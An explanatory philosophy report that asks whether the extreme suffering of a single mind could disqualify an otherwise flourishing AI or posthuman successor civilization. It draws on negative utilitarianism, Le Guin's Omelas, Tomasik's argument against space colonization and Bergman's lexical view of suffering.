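# Can extreme suffering disqualify an otherwise flourishing AI successor civilization?

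## The question and the ideas it depends on

A successor civilization is a civilization of AI or posthuman minds that takes over from humanity as the main influence on the future. Some philosophers, scientists and technologists hope for one, usually because they expect its members to live happier or wiser lives than people do. Moral philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether happiness can make up for the worst suffering. This report asks whether the extreme suffering of a few minds, or of a single one, could disqualify a successor civilization in which everyone else flourishes. Extreme suffering means suffering at or near the worst a mind can undergo, such as prolonged torture, though views differ on where it begins.

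The one-victim civilization is a simple test case for this question. A trillion digital minds flourish, while one other mind suffers extremely for its whole life. In the basic version, the flourishing and the suffering are unconnected, unlike in Ursula K. Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child.

### What "disqualify" could mean

Someone who thinks that the victim disqualifies this civilization could have any of four claims in mind:

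- The civilization is worse than the same civilization without the victim.
- It is worse than no successor at all.
- It would be wrong to create it.
- Someone should end it once it exists.

The claims that begin "worse than" belong to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better or worse. The claims about creating and ending concern which acts are right or wrong, and these don't follow from an axiology without another premise. The best-known such premise is consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but many people reject it.

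Almost everyone accepts that the civilization is worse than it would be without the victim. In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) assumes that whole lives can be ranked by welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Lives above a zero level are worth living, and lives below it are not. The victim's life is far below zero, so a world that contained only the victim would presumably be worse than an empty one. Mogensen finds it very plausible that adding the same people to two worlds cannot change how the worlds rank. He calls this principle separability and writes it as X ≽ Y if and only if X + Z ≽ Y + Z, where "≽" means "is at least as good as" and Z is a group of people who exist either way. So if the same trillion flourishing minds are added to both the empty world and the victim's, the trillion alone are better than the trillion plus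 the victim.

Most people who reject separability also conclude that the victim's existence makes the outcome worse. Average utilitarians, for example, rank outcomes by mean welfare, and the victim lowers the mean, though only by about a trillionth of the gap between the victim's welfare and everyone else's. To disagree, someone would have to hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse *for* somebody, and that the victim, who would otherwise never have existed, is not worse off for existing. Few people are willing to say that about a life of torture.

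But this agreement does little to settle whether extreme suffering can disqualify a civilization. Any civilization that could have been better is worse than some improved version of itself, and nobody would call it disqualified for that.

The dispute begins with the claim that the civilization is worse than no successor, meaning a future in which these minds never exist and nobody else takes their place. Total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of welfare and count suffering as negative welfare on the same scale as happiness, can answer with arithmetic. Suppose each of a trillion flourishing lives is worth +1 and the victim's life is worth minus a million. The sum is still very nearly a trillion. If the victim's life were worth minus two trillion, the sum would be negative, but tripling the number of flourishing minds would make it positive again. People who think that no amount of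 happiness makes up for a life like the victim's will consider this arithmetic irrelevant, whatever the numbers.

Comparing the civilization with no successor is also different from comparing it with a continued human future. Human history contains much torture, and a long human future would probably contain more. Someone who gives extreme suffering absolute priority could therefore rank the one-victim civilization below an empty future but well above a human one.

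Neither comparison necessarily settles whether it would be wrong to create the civilization. Many people believe in constraints, which are moral rules against treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would bring about a better outcome. A person could think the one-victim civilization is much better than nothing and still think that knowingly bringing the victim into existence breaks such a rule. Creating a civilization might also be permissible even if it compares badly. Mogensen points out that the view that some suffering cannot be made up for is only part of an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and that we may have strong reasons to keep humanity going that do not come from comparing populations.

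Ending the civilization would kill a trillion minds who are glad to be alive. The proposal is only worth discussing if nobody can rescue the victim or relieve its pain, and even then it spares the victim only the suffering still to come. So one can consistently hold that nobody should have made this civilization and that nobody may now destroy it. Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who defends negative utilitarianism, discusses a similar case called "Paradise with Suffering". In it, the world has become a paradise but would contain some suffering, possibly mild and brief, if it went on, and someone can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Knutsson takes negative utilitarianism to be a criterion of right action, on which an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of negative welfare. By that criterion, the killing is right, and so is ending the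 one-victim civilization, unless the act would cause more suffering elsewhere.

### Who hopes for a successor

In a passage that Knutsson translates, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö writes that if we could replace humans with beings who are wiser, more peaceful and more innovative, who have a greater appetite for life and who cope better with threats to their existence, we should step down in their favour. He expects the process to begin with genetically improved people and continue with artificial intelligences, and he imagines a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö writes of replacing people but, as far as Knutsson knows, not of killing them, and that Tännsjö may have a gradual process in mind.

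Every light in that sky is blissful, so the passage doesn't cover a robot that suffers. Tännsjö's theory does, though. Knutsson describes him as a traditional utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and so would subtract a single robot's misery from an enormous sum of happiness. Knutsson responds with a darker picture of the future, in which torture is far worse than any so far, and adapts Tännsjö's phrase to ask why we should not step down to spare those victims from ever existing.

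In his interview series "Worthy Successor", Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast *The Trajectory*, asks guests which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future after humanity. The series had reached its thirty-fourth episode by September 2026, and the guests' answers vary considerably. In *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees described humanity as a stepping stone and said that squandering the chance of a more diverse and potent future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad who led work on mathematically verifiable AI at a British government research agency, thinks intelligence, sentience and survival are not enough. He asks for wisdom, by which he means a grasp of facts about what ought to be. Two other episodes refer to happiness in their titles: *A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian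 Life*, with the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, and *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, with the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer.

Faggella's own standard seems to be different. David Shapiro (2026), who once held similar views but has given them up, reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. According to Shapiro, Faggella also speaks of a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside.

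David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, is the only one of these guests who puts suffering first. He told Faggella (2026), in *A Negative Utilitarian Vision for AGI*, that our most important duty is to redesign the biology of all sentient life so that no creature suffers and experience varies only between degrees of bliss. But Pearce regards "digital mind" as an oxymoron. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because they bind many features into a unified experience. On his view, the one-victim civilization as described contains neither a victim nor flourishing. Faggella links from the same episode to an essay on his own site, *Negative Utilitarianism Won't Take Us Where We Need to Go*.

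The idea reached a wider public in May 2026, when Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). One participant, former member of Congress Brad Carson, disagreed with the idea and argued that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Samuel defines AI successionists as people who see AI as our rightful heir. They think that AIs could become morally superior to us, and that we should hand the world over to them even if we go extinct as a result. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes this definition and calls it too narrow, since many people who want posthumans to take over want them to be transformed versions of us and oppose handing the world to separate machines. The difference hardly matters for the question about the victim, because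 an uploaded human can presumably suffer as badly as an artificial mind, if either can suffer at all.

Moral superiority, wisdom, consciousness and potency do not refer to suffering, and a civilization could score well on all of them with the victim inside it. If truly wise beings would not leave a mind in torment, the one-victim civilization would be hard to bring about, but we would still have to decide how to judge it. Bliss and joy are more closely related to suffering, but they leave open whether a shortfall in one life can count against a surplus in the rest.

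Some people oppose succession for reasons unrelated to suffering. The essay *why i am not a successionist* grants that utilitarians should accept replacement by an AI that really does maximise value, but opposes succession because of a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's family. That preference is an equally strong reason to reject a successor with no victims.

### Offsetting and lexical priority

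A bad is offset when there is enough good elsewhere to make the whole better than if neither existed. Within one life, a race well run might offset the hard training session before it. In the one-victim civilization, the good and the bad fall to different minds, and much of the disagreement is about whether good can offset bad in that case.

On an Archimedean view, such as total utilitarianism, enough of any good or bad, however small, can outweigh any other, however large. The name comes from a property of ordinary numbers, which is that any positive number added to itself enough times will exceed any other number you choose.

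The opposite idea is lexical priority, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baboon" because *a* comes before *b*, and later letters matter only when the first letters tie. Similarly, one thing has lexical priority over another when no amount of the second can make up for some amount of the first. If we rank outcomes first by suffering and then by happiness, the outcome with less suffering always ranks higher, and happiness decides only between outcomes with equal suffering. We can also give priority only to suffering beyond some terrible level, and weigh milder pains against happiness when outcomes tie on that extreme suffering.

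### Four kinds of negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism is the family of views that give suffering more weight than happiness. The philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name in 1958 in a reply to Karl Popper, who had written that pain and pleasure are not morally symmetrical. Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* sorts these views into four types by how heavily they weight suffering over happiness. Ord calls the most extreme type "absolute", but the table uses Mogensen's term, "classical".

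| Kind | What happiness counts for | The one-victim civilization compared with no successor |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing; we should minimise total suffering | Worse |
| Lexical | It breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering | Worse |
| Lexical threshold | It can offset suffering up to some level, and none beyond it | Worse, if one such life is beyond the level |
| Weak | Something, but less than suffering | Better, unless suffering weighs enormously more |

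The verdicts in the classical and lexical rows don't depend on the suffering being extreme. If the victim were removed and one of the trillion pricked a thumb, the civilization would still be worse than nothing. Ord bases his objections to both views on this feature. He first imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people only the mild pleasures of "muzak and potatoes". A classical negative utilitarian must be indifferent to the loss. He then imagines a utopia in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds the smell of the rose well worth it. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce the whole world to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick.

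Both cases assume that joy is good for those who feel it, which Knutsson denies. He holds that nothing has positive final value for an individual and that no experience rises above neutral. He thinks that what people call happiness is relief or the absence of trouble. If he is right, the trillion minds are free of problems but not flourishing in the sense that the test case intends, and their lives contain nothing positive to weigh against the victim's suffering. He admits that the disagreement comes down to fundamental judgments and that he is unsure what more anyone can say. Most people will side with Ord when they think of the best days of their lives.

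Ord opposes all four views, and Knutsson has called his account of them uncharitable, but his divisions are still useful. Mogensen takes the lexical threshold view's longer name, "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", from Ord's essay, though he does not claim that we should accept the view. Ord includes consequentialism in each kind of negative utilitarianism, while Mogensen uses the name only for the ranking of outcomes. Here, the lexical threshold view also means only that ranking.

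Weak negative utilitarianism gives suffering more weight than happiness, but a moderate extra weight does not change the verdict on the one-victim civilization. If each flourishing life is again worth +1 and the victim's life is a million times as bad, giving suffering ten times the weight raises the deduction from a million to ten million, against a trillion for the flourishing lives. Suffering would have to count more than a million times as much as happiness to change the verdict. (These figures assume that happiness and suffering share a common unit, which Ord doubts is possible on this view.) Ord also describes people who weigh happiness and suffering equally but believe that suffering predominates in most human lives or is often easier to do something about. They have no reason to disagree with the total utilitarian about this case, because its facts are given.

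That leaves the lexical threshold view as the one on which extreme suffering, as such, could disqualify a civilization. Mogensen defines it exactly. There is some extremely negative level of lifetime welfare, L<sub>tortured</sub>, such that for any population X and any population Y made up only of lives worth living,

X ≻ X + Y + [L<sub>tortured</sub>],

where "≻" means "is better than" and the brackets stand for one person at that level. Let Y be the trillion flourishing minds and the bracketed life the victim's. Then adding the civilization makes things worse whatever X is: an empty universe, or one already full of other happy creatures.

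Ord's looser definition requires only *some amount* of suffering that no happiness can outweigh, and that amount could be a million people in agony. Someone who set the threshold there could accept the one-victim civilization but reject one with a million victims. Mogensen notes that the threshold for how bad a life must be can also be so low that hardly any life would reach it. So two people who both accept a threshold may still disagree about the one-victim civilization, depending on how bad a life has to be and how many such lives it takes.

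## The Omelas objection to a flourishing future

The essayist Brian Tomasik has used the city of Omelas, the best-known depiction of a happy society with a single victim, to argue against spreading posthuman life through space. Whether his comparison works depends on the exact conditions for Omelas's happiness.

### The city and the child

Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes the Festival of Summer in a city by the sea, where processions with music and dancing head to a meadow for a horse race. Omelas has no king, soldiers, slaves or secret police. Its people are intelligent, passionate adults, and the narrator insists that they are no simpler than we are. Worried that we won't believe in them, the narrator invites us to choose some of the city's details ourselves, such as whether it has trains or orgies.

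The narrator then asks whether we accept the festival, the city and the joy, assumes that we don't, and goes on to describe a child locked in a windowless cellar room. The child is nearly ten but looks about six. It lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, and it has festering sores from sitting in its own excrement. It is terrified of the two mops in the corner. It remembers sunlight and its mother's voice, and sometimes it promises to be good if someone will let it out, but nobody answers.

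Everyone in Omelas knows about the child, and parents usually tell their children about it when they are between eight and twelve. The city's beauty, friendships, health, harvests and even weather depend on the child's misery. If anyone brought the child into the light and cleaned, fed and comforted it, the happiness of Omelas would end that day. Nobody may even say a kind word to it. The narrator never explains how the misery produces the happiness.

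Young people who see the child go home in tears or in a rage, and some brood for years. In time most of them decide that the child is too damaged to benefit much from freedom, and they accept the terms. According to the narrator, knowing about the child makes them gentle with other children and makes their music poignant. But a few people walk out of the city, each alone, and never come back. The narrator cannot describe where they are going and admits that the place may not exist.

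The people who leave Omelas don't rescue the child or bring down the city. They refuse to take part, which is a much weaker position than holding that someone should end Omelas. In Typebar Magazine, Alexander B. Joy discusses a 2024 story by Isabel J. Kim that imagines a more drastic response, in which rebels keep killing the child and the citizens keep choosing another.

In a 2016 afterword, Le Guin made the terms harsher by writing that as soon as someone rescues the child, everybody else will begin to suffer as hopelessly as the child does now. On those terms, even someone who cares only about preventing extreme suffering should leave the child in the cellar, because a rescue would replace one victim with thousands. That person could still wish that nobody had founded Omelas. In the story itself, a rescue would end the citizens' prosperity, beauty and delight. If they would lose nothing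 else, the same person should rescue the child.

### James and Dostoevsky

Le Guin subtitled the story "Variations on a theme by William James". The theme comes from *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address the American philosopher and psychologist gave at Yale in February 1891. James imagines a world in which millions live in permanent happiness on condition that one lost soul, at the far edge of things, leads a life of lonely torture. He expects us to feel an impulse to take the happiness, but also to feel immediately how hideous it would be to enjoy it after deliberately accepting such a bargain.

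James uses the case as psychological evidence that some moral feelings don't come from associating acts with pleasure and pain. He doesn't conclude that no amount of happiness could outweigh the torture. Later in the same address he proposes that, since we cannot satisfy every demand, we should satisfy as many as we can, and that the best act is the one that leaves the least sum of dissatisfactions. This principle seems to favour the millions over the lost soul. He also denies that there are any absolute evils. In *The Morality of Creation*, a literary study of the story, Knapp (1985) claims that Le Guin and James agree in rejecting the greatest happiness of the greatest number as a moral criterion. That claim fits James's sentence about the lost soul much better than it fits the rest of the address.

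Fyodor Dostoevsky described a similar case eleven years before James, in his novel *The Brothers Karamazov*. In the chapter *Rebellion*, Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about a five-year-old girl whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing outhouse overnight. Ivan is attacking the religious hope for a final harmony in which everyone will understand what the suffering was for. He says that this harmony isn't worth the tears of that one child, and he respectfully returns his ticket to it.

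His reason is that nothing could atone for the tears. Sending the torturers to hell would not help, since the child has already suffered. A mother may forgive a torturer for her own grief, but she has no right to forgive him for what her child went through. Ivan then asks Alyosha whether he would agree to be the architect of a world where everyone is happy in the end, if building it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says no. He also denies that people would accept happiness on those terms and stay happy, although most citizens of Omelas do. But Alyosha replies to Ivan that Christ can forgive everything because he gave his innocent blood for everyone.

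Without the theology, Ivan's reason is an objection to offsetting. In the one-victim civilization, all the happiness goes to other minds, and none of them is entitled to accept it as compensation on the victim's behalf. A total utilitarian can agree with that and reply that offsetting concerns only the value of the civilization as a whole.

Le Guin said she had been unable to reread Dostoevsky since she was twenty-five and had forgotten his version. She met the idea in James with a shock of recognition. Knapp doubts that she had forgotten Dostoevsky's version altogether. James's lost soul has no particular age or surroundings, while Le Guin's victim is a young child alone in filth, like the girl in Ivan's story. Knapp also thinks that Dostoevsky and Le Guin are both concerned with the guilt of whoever creates such a world, and that James, who treats the bargain as given, is not. In Omelas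 the guilty creators include the narrator and the readers who helped imagine the city. A successor civilization would have creators too, so Ivan's question about the architect is more relevant than James's lost soul to whether building one would be wrong.

### A story about disbelief

Some readers think the philosophical use of Omelas misses what the story is about. In the LessWrong forum post *Omelas Is Perfectly Misread*, Tobias H argues that the story is mainly about our inability to believe in a utopia without a catch. The narrator spends more than half the story on the happy city and complains that we have a bad habit of finding "only evil interesting". The narrator introduces the child only after supposing that we still don't believe in Omelas, and then asks whether its people are not more credible now.

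Tobias H calls this reading very rare, but the observation behind it already appears in *Ursula Le Guin's The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas Defies Genre* (2017), which describes the city as too happy to be believed. Joy goes further than either, arguing that the child is a prop for readers whose imagination has failed and that the people who leave are looking for a happiness that needs no victim. *One Does Not Simply Walk Away from Omelas*, a reply to Tobias H, likewise interprets those who leave as the few citizens who can believe in a utopia without a catch.

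This reading explains the first half of the story and the missing mechanism well, but it is less convincing as a complete account. Tobias H admits being confused by the ending, and Le Guin's own comments mostly count against the reading. She wrote that the dilemma of the American conscience could hardly be better stated than in James's sentence, and in her afterword she treats the bargain as central to the story. But she also wrote there that a story may have no definitive reading, and this one could be about both disbelief and the bargain.

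Very little of the philosophy depends on which reading of the story is right. Readers can judge a hypothetical case whatever its inventor meant by it, so anyone who wants to know whether a trillion happy minds can make up for one tormented mind can stipulate both. The reading still matters in two ways. First, we can't cite Le Guin as an opponent of Omelas, because she insisted that she raises a question in the story and offers no answer. Second, the reading is a warning about how we imagine the future. If we find a happy civilization believable only once it has a victim, we may assume that its happiness requires the victim, and compare it only with having no civilization. We would then overlook a third possibility, the same civilization without the victim, which the rules of Omelas exclude.

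### Tomasik's argument

Tomasik (2013), in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, takes up the hope of filling the reachable universe with a posthuman paradise. His argument amounts to this:

1. Omelas should not exist, because the happiness of its citizens does not justify the child's suffering.
2. A spacefaring posthuman civilization would have vastly more minds and computing power than we do, and we can never make the risk of extreme suffering among those minds low enough.
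3. In expectation, such a future therefore contains far more suffering for each happy life than Omelas does.
4. If the suffering in Omelas is reason enough for it not to exist, greater suffering in a worse proportion to happiness is reason enough to doubt the larger project.
5. So anyone who thinks that Omelas should not exist should also doubt that we ought to bring about a spacefaring posthuman future.

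Tomasik addresses his argument to readers who hold the first premise, and he adds a weaker conclusion for those who reject it. He sees a real chance that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, so he thinks even people who welcome Omelas should have doubts about the future they are working towards.

Tomasik himself rejected the first premise when he read the story in 2006. He decided that Omelas was not as bad as it seemed, because dwelling on the child meant ignoring the scale of the joy elsewhere in the city. He later came to lean towards negative utilitarianism, and in 2013 he adopted its classical form, which holds that happiness and life have no intrinsic value. By 2022 he again gave happiness a tiny bit of value, but held that even vast quantities of intense happiness cannot compete with extreme suffering as a moral priority.

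To persuade readers who feel as he did in 2006, Tomasik describes the death of a sixteen-year-old Turkish girl whose relatives buried her alive for talking to boys. The soil in her lungs showed that she had been conscious. He narrates her last minutes breath by breath and says that other people's enjoyment does not compensate for them. He also mentions 1.4 million pigs that South Koreans buried alive in 2011, and asks whether we would bury the pigs ourselves if that were the way to create new, happy individuals. Few people would. He then asks why, if we would not cause severe suffering to bring happy people into existence, we should create the conditions for natural and social forces to do so.

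Defenders of space settlement can answer that last question by pointing out that many people think inflicting harm is worse than allowing or risking it. People who hold this view can refuse to bury pigs without having to refuse every project in which something equally bad might happen. Tomasik says that the two choices have the same outcome. Even if they do, only a consequentialist would conclude from this that they are equally wrong.

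Tomasik also draws a comparison with process theology, in which God has limited power and urges the universe towards richer experience, knowing that this makes both greater good and greater evil possible. He thinks humanity is in roughly this position towards the far future. He quotes the theologian John Hick, who doubted that the victims of Auschwitz could share such a God's view that the total was good on balance. Applied to the far future, Hick's doubt is close to Ivan's complaint, with future engineers in the place of God.

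His second and third premises are predictions, and he supports them only briefly. More computing power increases the capacity to create suffering, but it also increases the capacity to create happiness and perhaps to prevent suffering. Tomasik gives no figures in the essay for how likely the bad outcomes are. Readers would want those figures unless they already give suffering such overwhelming weight that even a small chance of these outcomes is enough to persuade them.

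The fourth premise is less secure than Tomasik suggests. He says that the implication holds regardless of why someone finds Omelas repugnant, but a reader who objects to the citizens living off the child's misery may not have the same objection to suffering that benefits nobody. The argument is strongest against readers who object to the suffering itself.

Tomasik asks his readers to be careful about which future they are helping to bring about, but he does not conclude that anyone should try to stop the posthuman future. He suspects that most people would prefer to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) if they understood the risk to human survival. But he sees no acceptable way to do it, since most people would regard either a collapse of society or a world government that banned the technology as a catastrophe.

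### How a successor civilization differs from Omelas

The child's suffering in Omelas is necessary, certain, known to everyone and confined to one person. Suffering in a civilization that designs its own minds need not have any of these features.

Knapp complains that the bargain is illogical as well as indecent, because there is no reason why a child's suffering should make anyone happy. Le Guin answers that the rules of the story make the suffering necessary, but a real civilization would not have to follow those rules. Its designers might be able to build every mind so that it could not suffer extremely, or to switch off extreme pain wherever it appeared. If so, the objection to successor civilizations in general is much weaker, because the obvious remedy is to build one without the victim. Designers who included a victim they could have spared without sacrificing anything would be more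 culpable than the citizens of Omelas, who can plead that a rescue would ruin thousands of lives.

However, whether the suffering was avoidable doesn't affect how the one-victim civilization compares with having no successor, because the civilization contains the same happiness and suffering either way. Tomasik would in any case deny that designers could avoid all of it, since he thinks creating astronomical numbers of minds carries a risk of terrible suffering that nobody can eliminate. If he is right, a large enough civilization can't exist without that risk, even though the victims' suffering benefits no one else.

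The element of chance is the difference that Tomasik himself discusses. He concedes that a posthuman civilization could in theory eliminate all suffering within its reach, and that a failure to do so would be an accident. He replies that the people of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they cannot have their paradise without its misery, just as we cannot have the posthuman future without some probability of massive suffering.

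This shows that good intentions do not distinguish the two cases, but not that a risk is as bad as a certainty. Parents who decide to have a child accept a small chance that the child will suffer horribly, and hardly anyone thinks this is as bad as founding Omelas. The reply is stronger if each of an enormous number of minds runs a small, separate risk, because some of them will then almost certainly suffer, even though we don't know which. It is weaker if the danger is that the whole civilization turns out badly, since there may then be a good chance of no victims. People who simply minimise expected suffering consider a one-in-ten chance of ten victims as bad as one certain victim, so uncertainty alone does not weaken the objection for them. For most other people it does, and more so when disaster is less likely.

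Everybody in Omelas knows about the child, whereas a successor civilization might not notice its victims. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) raises the possibility that people will cause AI suffering by accident. Such suffering might not look the way we expect, which would make it hard to plan against. A civilization of digital minds that ran other minds for its own purposes could also cause suffering by accident, although beings who design minds might be much better than we are at detecting pain in them.

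James found the deliberate acceptance of the bargain hideous, and citizens who have never heard of the victim have not accepted it. They are not complicit in the way that the people of Omelas are, at least if they have taken reasonable care to look, so an objection to their conduct loses much of its force. But the objection to the outcome becomes somewhat stronger, because the victim still suffers and nobody will relieve or limit a torment that nobody has found. A civilization that cannot recognise suffering also doesn't know whether it has one victim or a billion, whereas the people of Omelas know that there is exactly one child in the cellar.

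The remaining consideration is scale. Le Guin's narrator speaks of the happiness of thousands, bought with the misery of one child. If Omelas has ten thousand citizens, a civilization of a trillion minds with the same proportion of victims would contain a hundred million of them, and Tomasik expects a worse proportion. For a total utilitarian, multiplying the happy and the miserable by the same factor doesn't change whether the whole is good, so only a worse proportion can turn approval into rejection. Someone who accepts a few victims but not millions will be alarmed by the number of victims, even at the same proportion. Scale can strengthen the objection on either view, especially for readers who were willing to accept Omelas.

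It adds less for readers who reject Omelas because of what one child goes through. One child's suffering was enough for them, and more happy citizens would not have changed their verdict. They have the same reason to refuse the one-victim civilization, even though it has about a hundred million times as many happy minds as a city of ten thousand.

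## The view that some suffering can never be outweighed

People who reject Omelas because of what one child goes through, however many citizens are happy, already believe something close to the lexical threshold view. Utilitarians often reply that this is a mistake in arithmetic, because if we can add welfare up, a large enough positive number must cancel any negative one. Aaron Bergman, who sees his position as a refinement of total utilitarianism, argued in a 2025 essay that adding up welfare does not commit anyone to offsetting. He also makes the separate and much more controversial claim that some suffering cannot be offset.

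### Adding welfare without ordinary numbers

Bergman reduces total utilitarianism to five premises: the rightness of acts depends on their consequences; only happiness and suffering matter in themselves; it makes no difference whose they are; the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it; and a greater sum is better. None of these specifies what kind of quantity welfare is. Utilitarians usually assume that it behaves like the real numbers, so that a day at the beach might be worth 15 and a paper cut −2. Such a scale is Archimedean, meaning that enough small amounts of happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. That conclusion depends on the choice of scale, which Bergman counts as a sixth premise.

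He proves this with a counterexample. Describe each world by a pair (S, H), where S counts instances of catastrophic suffering and H is a whole number, positive or negative, that records ordinary welfare. To combine two worlds, add the pairs part by part:

(S<sub>1</sub>, H<sub>1</sub>) + (S<sub>2</sub>, H<sub>2</sub>) = (S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub>, H<sub>1</sub> + H<sub>2</sub>).

Then rank the worlds lexically, by smaller S first and larger H second. Suppose that each flourishing life adds 1 to H and that the victim's life counts as one catastrophe. Some worlds then rank as follows, from best to worst:

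| World | (S, H) |
|---|---|
| Five flourishing minds | (0, 5) |
| Nobody at all | (0, 0) |
| A trillion lives that are bad but not catastrophic | (0, −1 trillion) |
| Two trillion flourishing minds and one victim | (1, 2 trillion) |
| The one-victim civilization | (1, 1 trillion) |

Happiness still counts in this ranking, since doubling the number of flourishing minds improves the civilization. But the doubled civilization remains worse than nothing, because no change in H can turn a 1 into a 0. Adding the one-victim civilization to the five flourishing minds gives (1, 1 trillion + 5), which is worse than the five alone. The ranking satisfies all five premises, and offsetting fails. It also has an unwelcome result in a middle row, where a trillion people with bad lives and no joy rank above a trillion flourishing people and one victim.

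Philosophers had made the mathematical point before Bergman. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) represents each life by two numbers, one for its important features and one for trivial ones such as mild pleasures. He adds the numbers separately and compares the important totals first. He argues that this still counts as totalism, whose core commitment is that more well-being is better. He calls the assumption that a single number can capture the value of a life substantive and controversial. The economist John Harsanyi derived the summing of welfare from conditions on individual and social preferences. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a more general version that allows summing vectors, which are lists of numbers like Bergman's pairs.

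However, vectors alone do not make any suffering impossible to offset. In the simplest ordering that Nebel discusses, the important number can be positive or negative. A horrible life at (−1, 0) and an excellent one at (2, 0) then add up to (1, 0), which is better than nothing. If the flourishing minds score above zero on the same component as the victim, a trillion of them can easily outweigh it. Bergman gets a different verdict because his S never falls below zero and no happiness, however sublime, can reduce it. That is a claim about what suffering and happiness are like, and algebra cannot establish it. (Nebel himself thinks the simple lexical ordering is too extreme.)

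Defenders of offsetting sometimes appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some real number. Bergman rejects one of these axioms, continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is a paradise, B a mediocre world and C a world with catastrophic suffering, Bergman thinks no gamble with any chance of C is as good as B. His preferences are not circular, so nobody can lead him through a series of trades that leaves him worse off by his own standards. But he has to prioritise avoiding even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe over any amount of happiness, which he accepts with some discomfort.

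Bergman's logical claim is correct. Total utilitarians can still put happiness and suffering on one scale of real numbers, as most do, but they need a reason for doing so other than the fact that they add up welfare.

### Torture for bliss

Bergman's main argument that some suffering really works like S is a thought experiment about a being that makes no errors of reasoning, knows exactly what every experience feels like, and cares only about its own pleasure and suffering. Because this being will live every life in the world, whatever is best for it is also best overall by total utilitarian standards. Someone offers it 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of bliss, lasting until the end of the universe if necessary.

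Bergman would refuse, and he thinks he would still refuse if he were ideally rational. He also imagines having accepted and looking back with all the torture behind him, and he expects that he would call it a terrible mistake. If the ideal being would refuse too, however much bliss is on offer, then a world with both the torture and the bliss is worse than a world with neither. (Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion from general principles about populations, without asking what anyone would choose.)

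Many people share the reaction. In a small survey of 99 people by Tomasik, about 45 per cent said they would not undergo even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness. But accepting the trade might be rational. One reader told Bergman that he would accept it without hesitation, and the ideal being, as described, could do the same.

The argument's weak point is that it relies on our imagination, and we cannot intuitively grasp the difference between ten billion years of bliss and ten billion times as many. If we refuse both offers with equal confidence, we may be failing to register how much larger one of them is. Our refusal is then compatible with either conclusion, that no amount of bliss would be enough or that the necessary amount is finite but enormous. The ideal being would know which is right, but we can only guess its answer.

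Bergman replies that this is an odd position for people who would refuse the trade themselves. They have to say that their refusal goes against their own deepest preferences, even in a case he designed to remove confusion and moral distraction. This gives them some reason to reconsider, but gives none to people who would accept the trade. Bergman says his thought experiment is not a proof, and that with such people he has reached the real disagreement. He has since become less sure of his conclusion, for reasons related to where the threshold falls.

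Critics have also varied the length of the torture in the offer. The trade seems much more reasonable if the torture lasts 70 minutes instead of 70 years, and worse if it lasts 70 billion years. But if intensity alone puts suffering over the threshold, its length should not affect whether bliss can offset it. Bergman began his essay meaning to say that even an instant of such suffering is too much, but ended up unsure what the ideal being would say about a few microseconds. He could say instead that suffering must also last long enough to cross the threshold. But he might then have to favor preventing an hour of agony for one person over preventing five minutes of the same agony for each of a million people, which is hard to believe.

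In other variations, the torture and the bliss happen at the same time, or the bliss goes to other people. Someone who would refuse the trade for personal gain might accept the torture for the sake of others. Neither change should matter if no happiness can offset the torture. Bergman answers that human brains cannot imagine two streams of experience at once, and that self-interest is an important part of the test.

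The order of the torture and the bliss seems to matter too, even though both sequences contain the same experiences. A being tortured first looks back on the torture from a state of bliss, while one tortured last looks back from a state of agony, in which the earlier bliss would presumably seem worthless. A judgment about the trade may therefore depend on when we ask for it.

### Asking the sufferer

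One response is to treat the judgment made during the suffering as decisive. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, suggests testing whether the person would agree, at each moment of the suffering, to continue in order to get something they value later. If they always would, happiness can outweigh the suffering. If at some point the pain is so bad that they would give up any later good to make it stop, the suffering is beyond the threshold.

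This test helps with one of Ord's objections to threshold views, that they make one intensity of suffering infinitely worse than another that is almost the same. Tomasik replies that the threshold is the point at which the sufferer would switch from pressing a "Continue" button to pressing "Stop". The sufferer's own choice determines that point, so philosophers don't have to pick a number.

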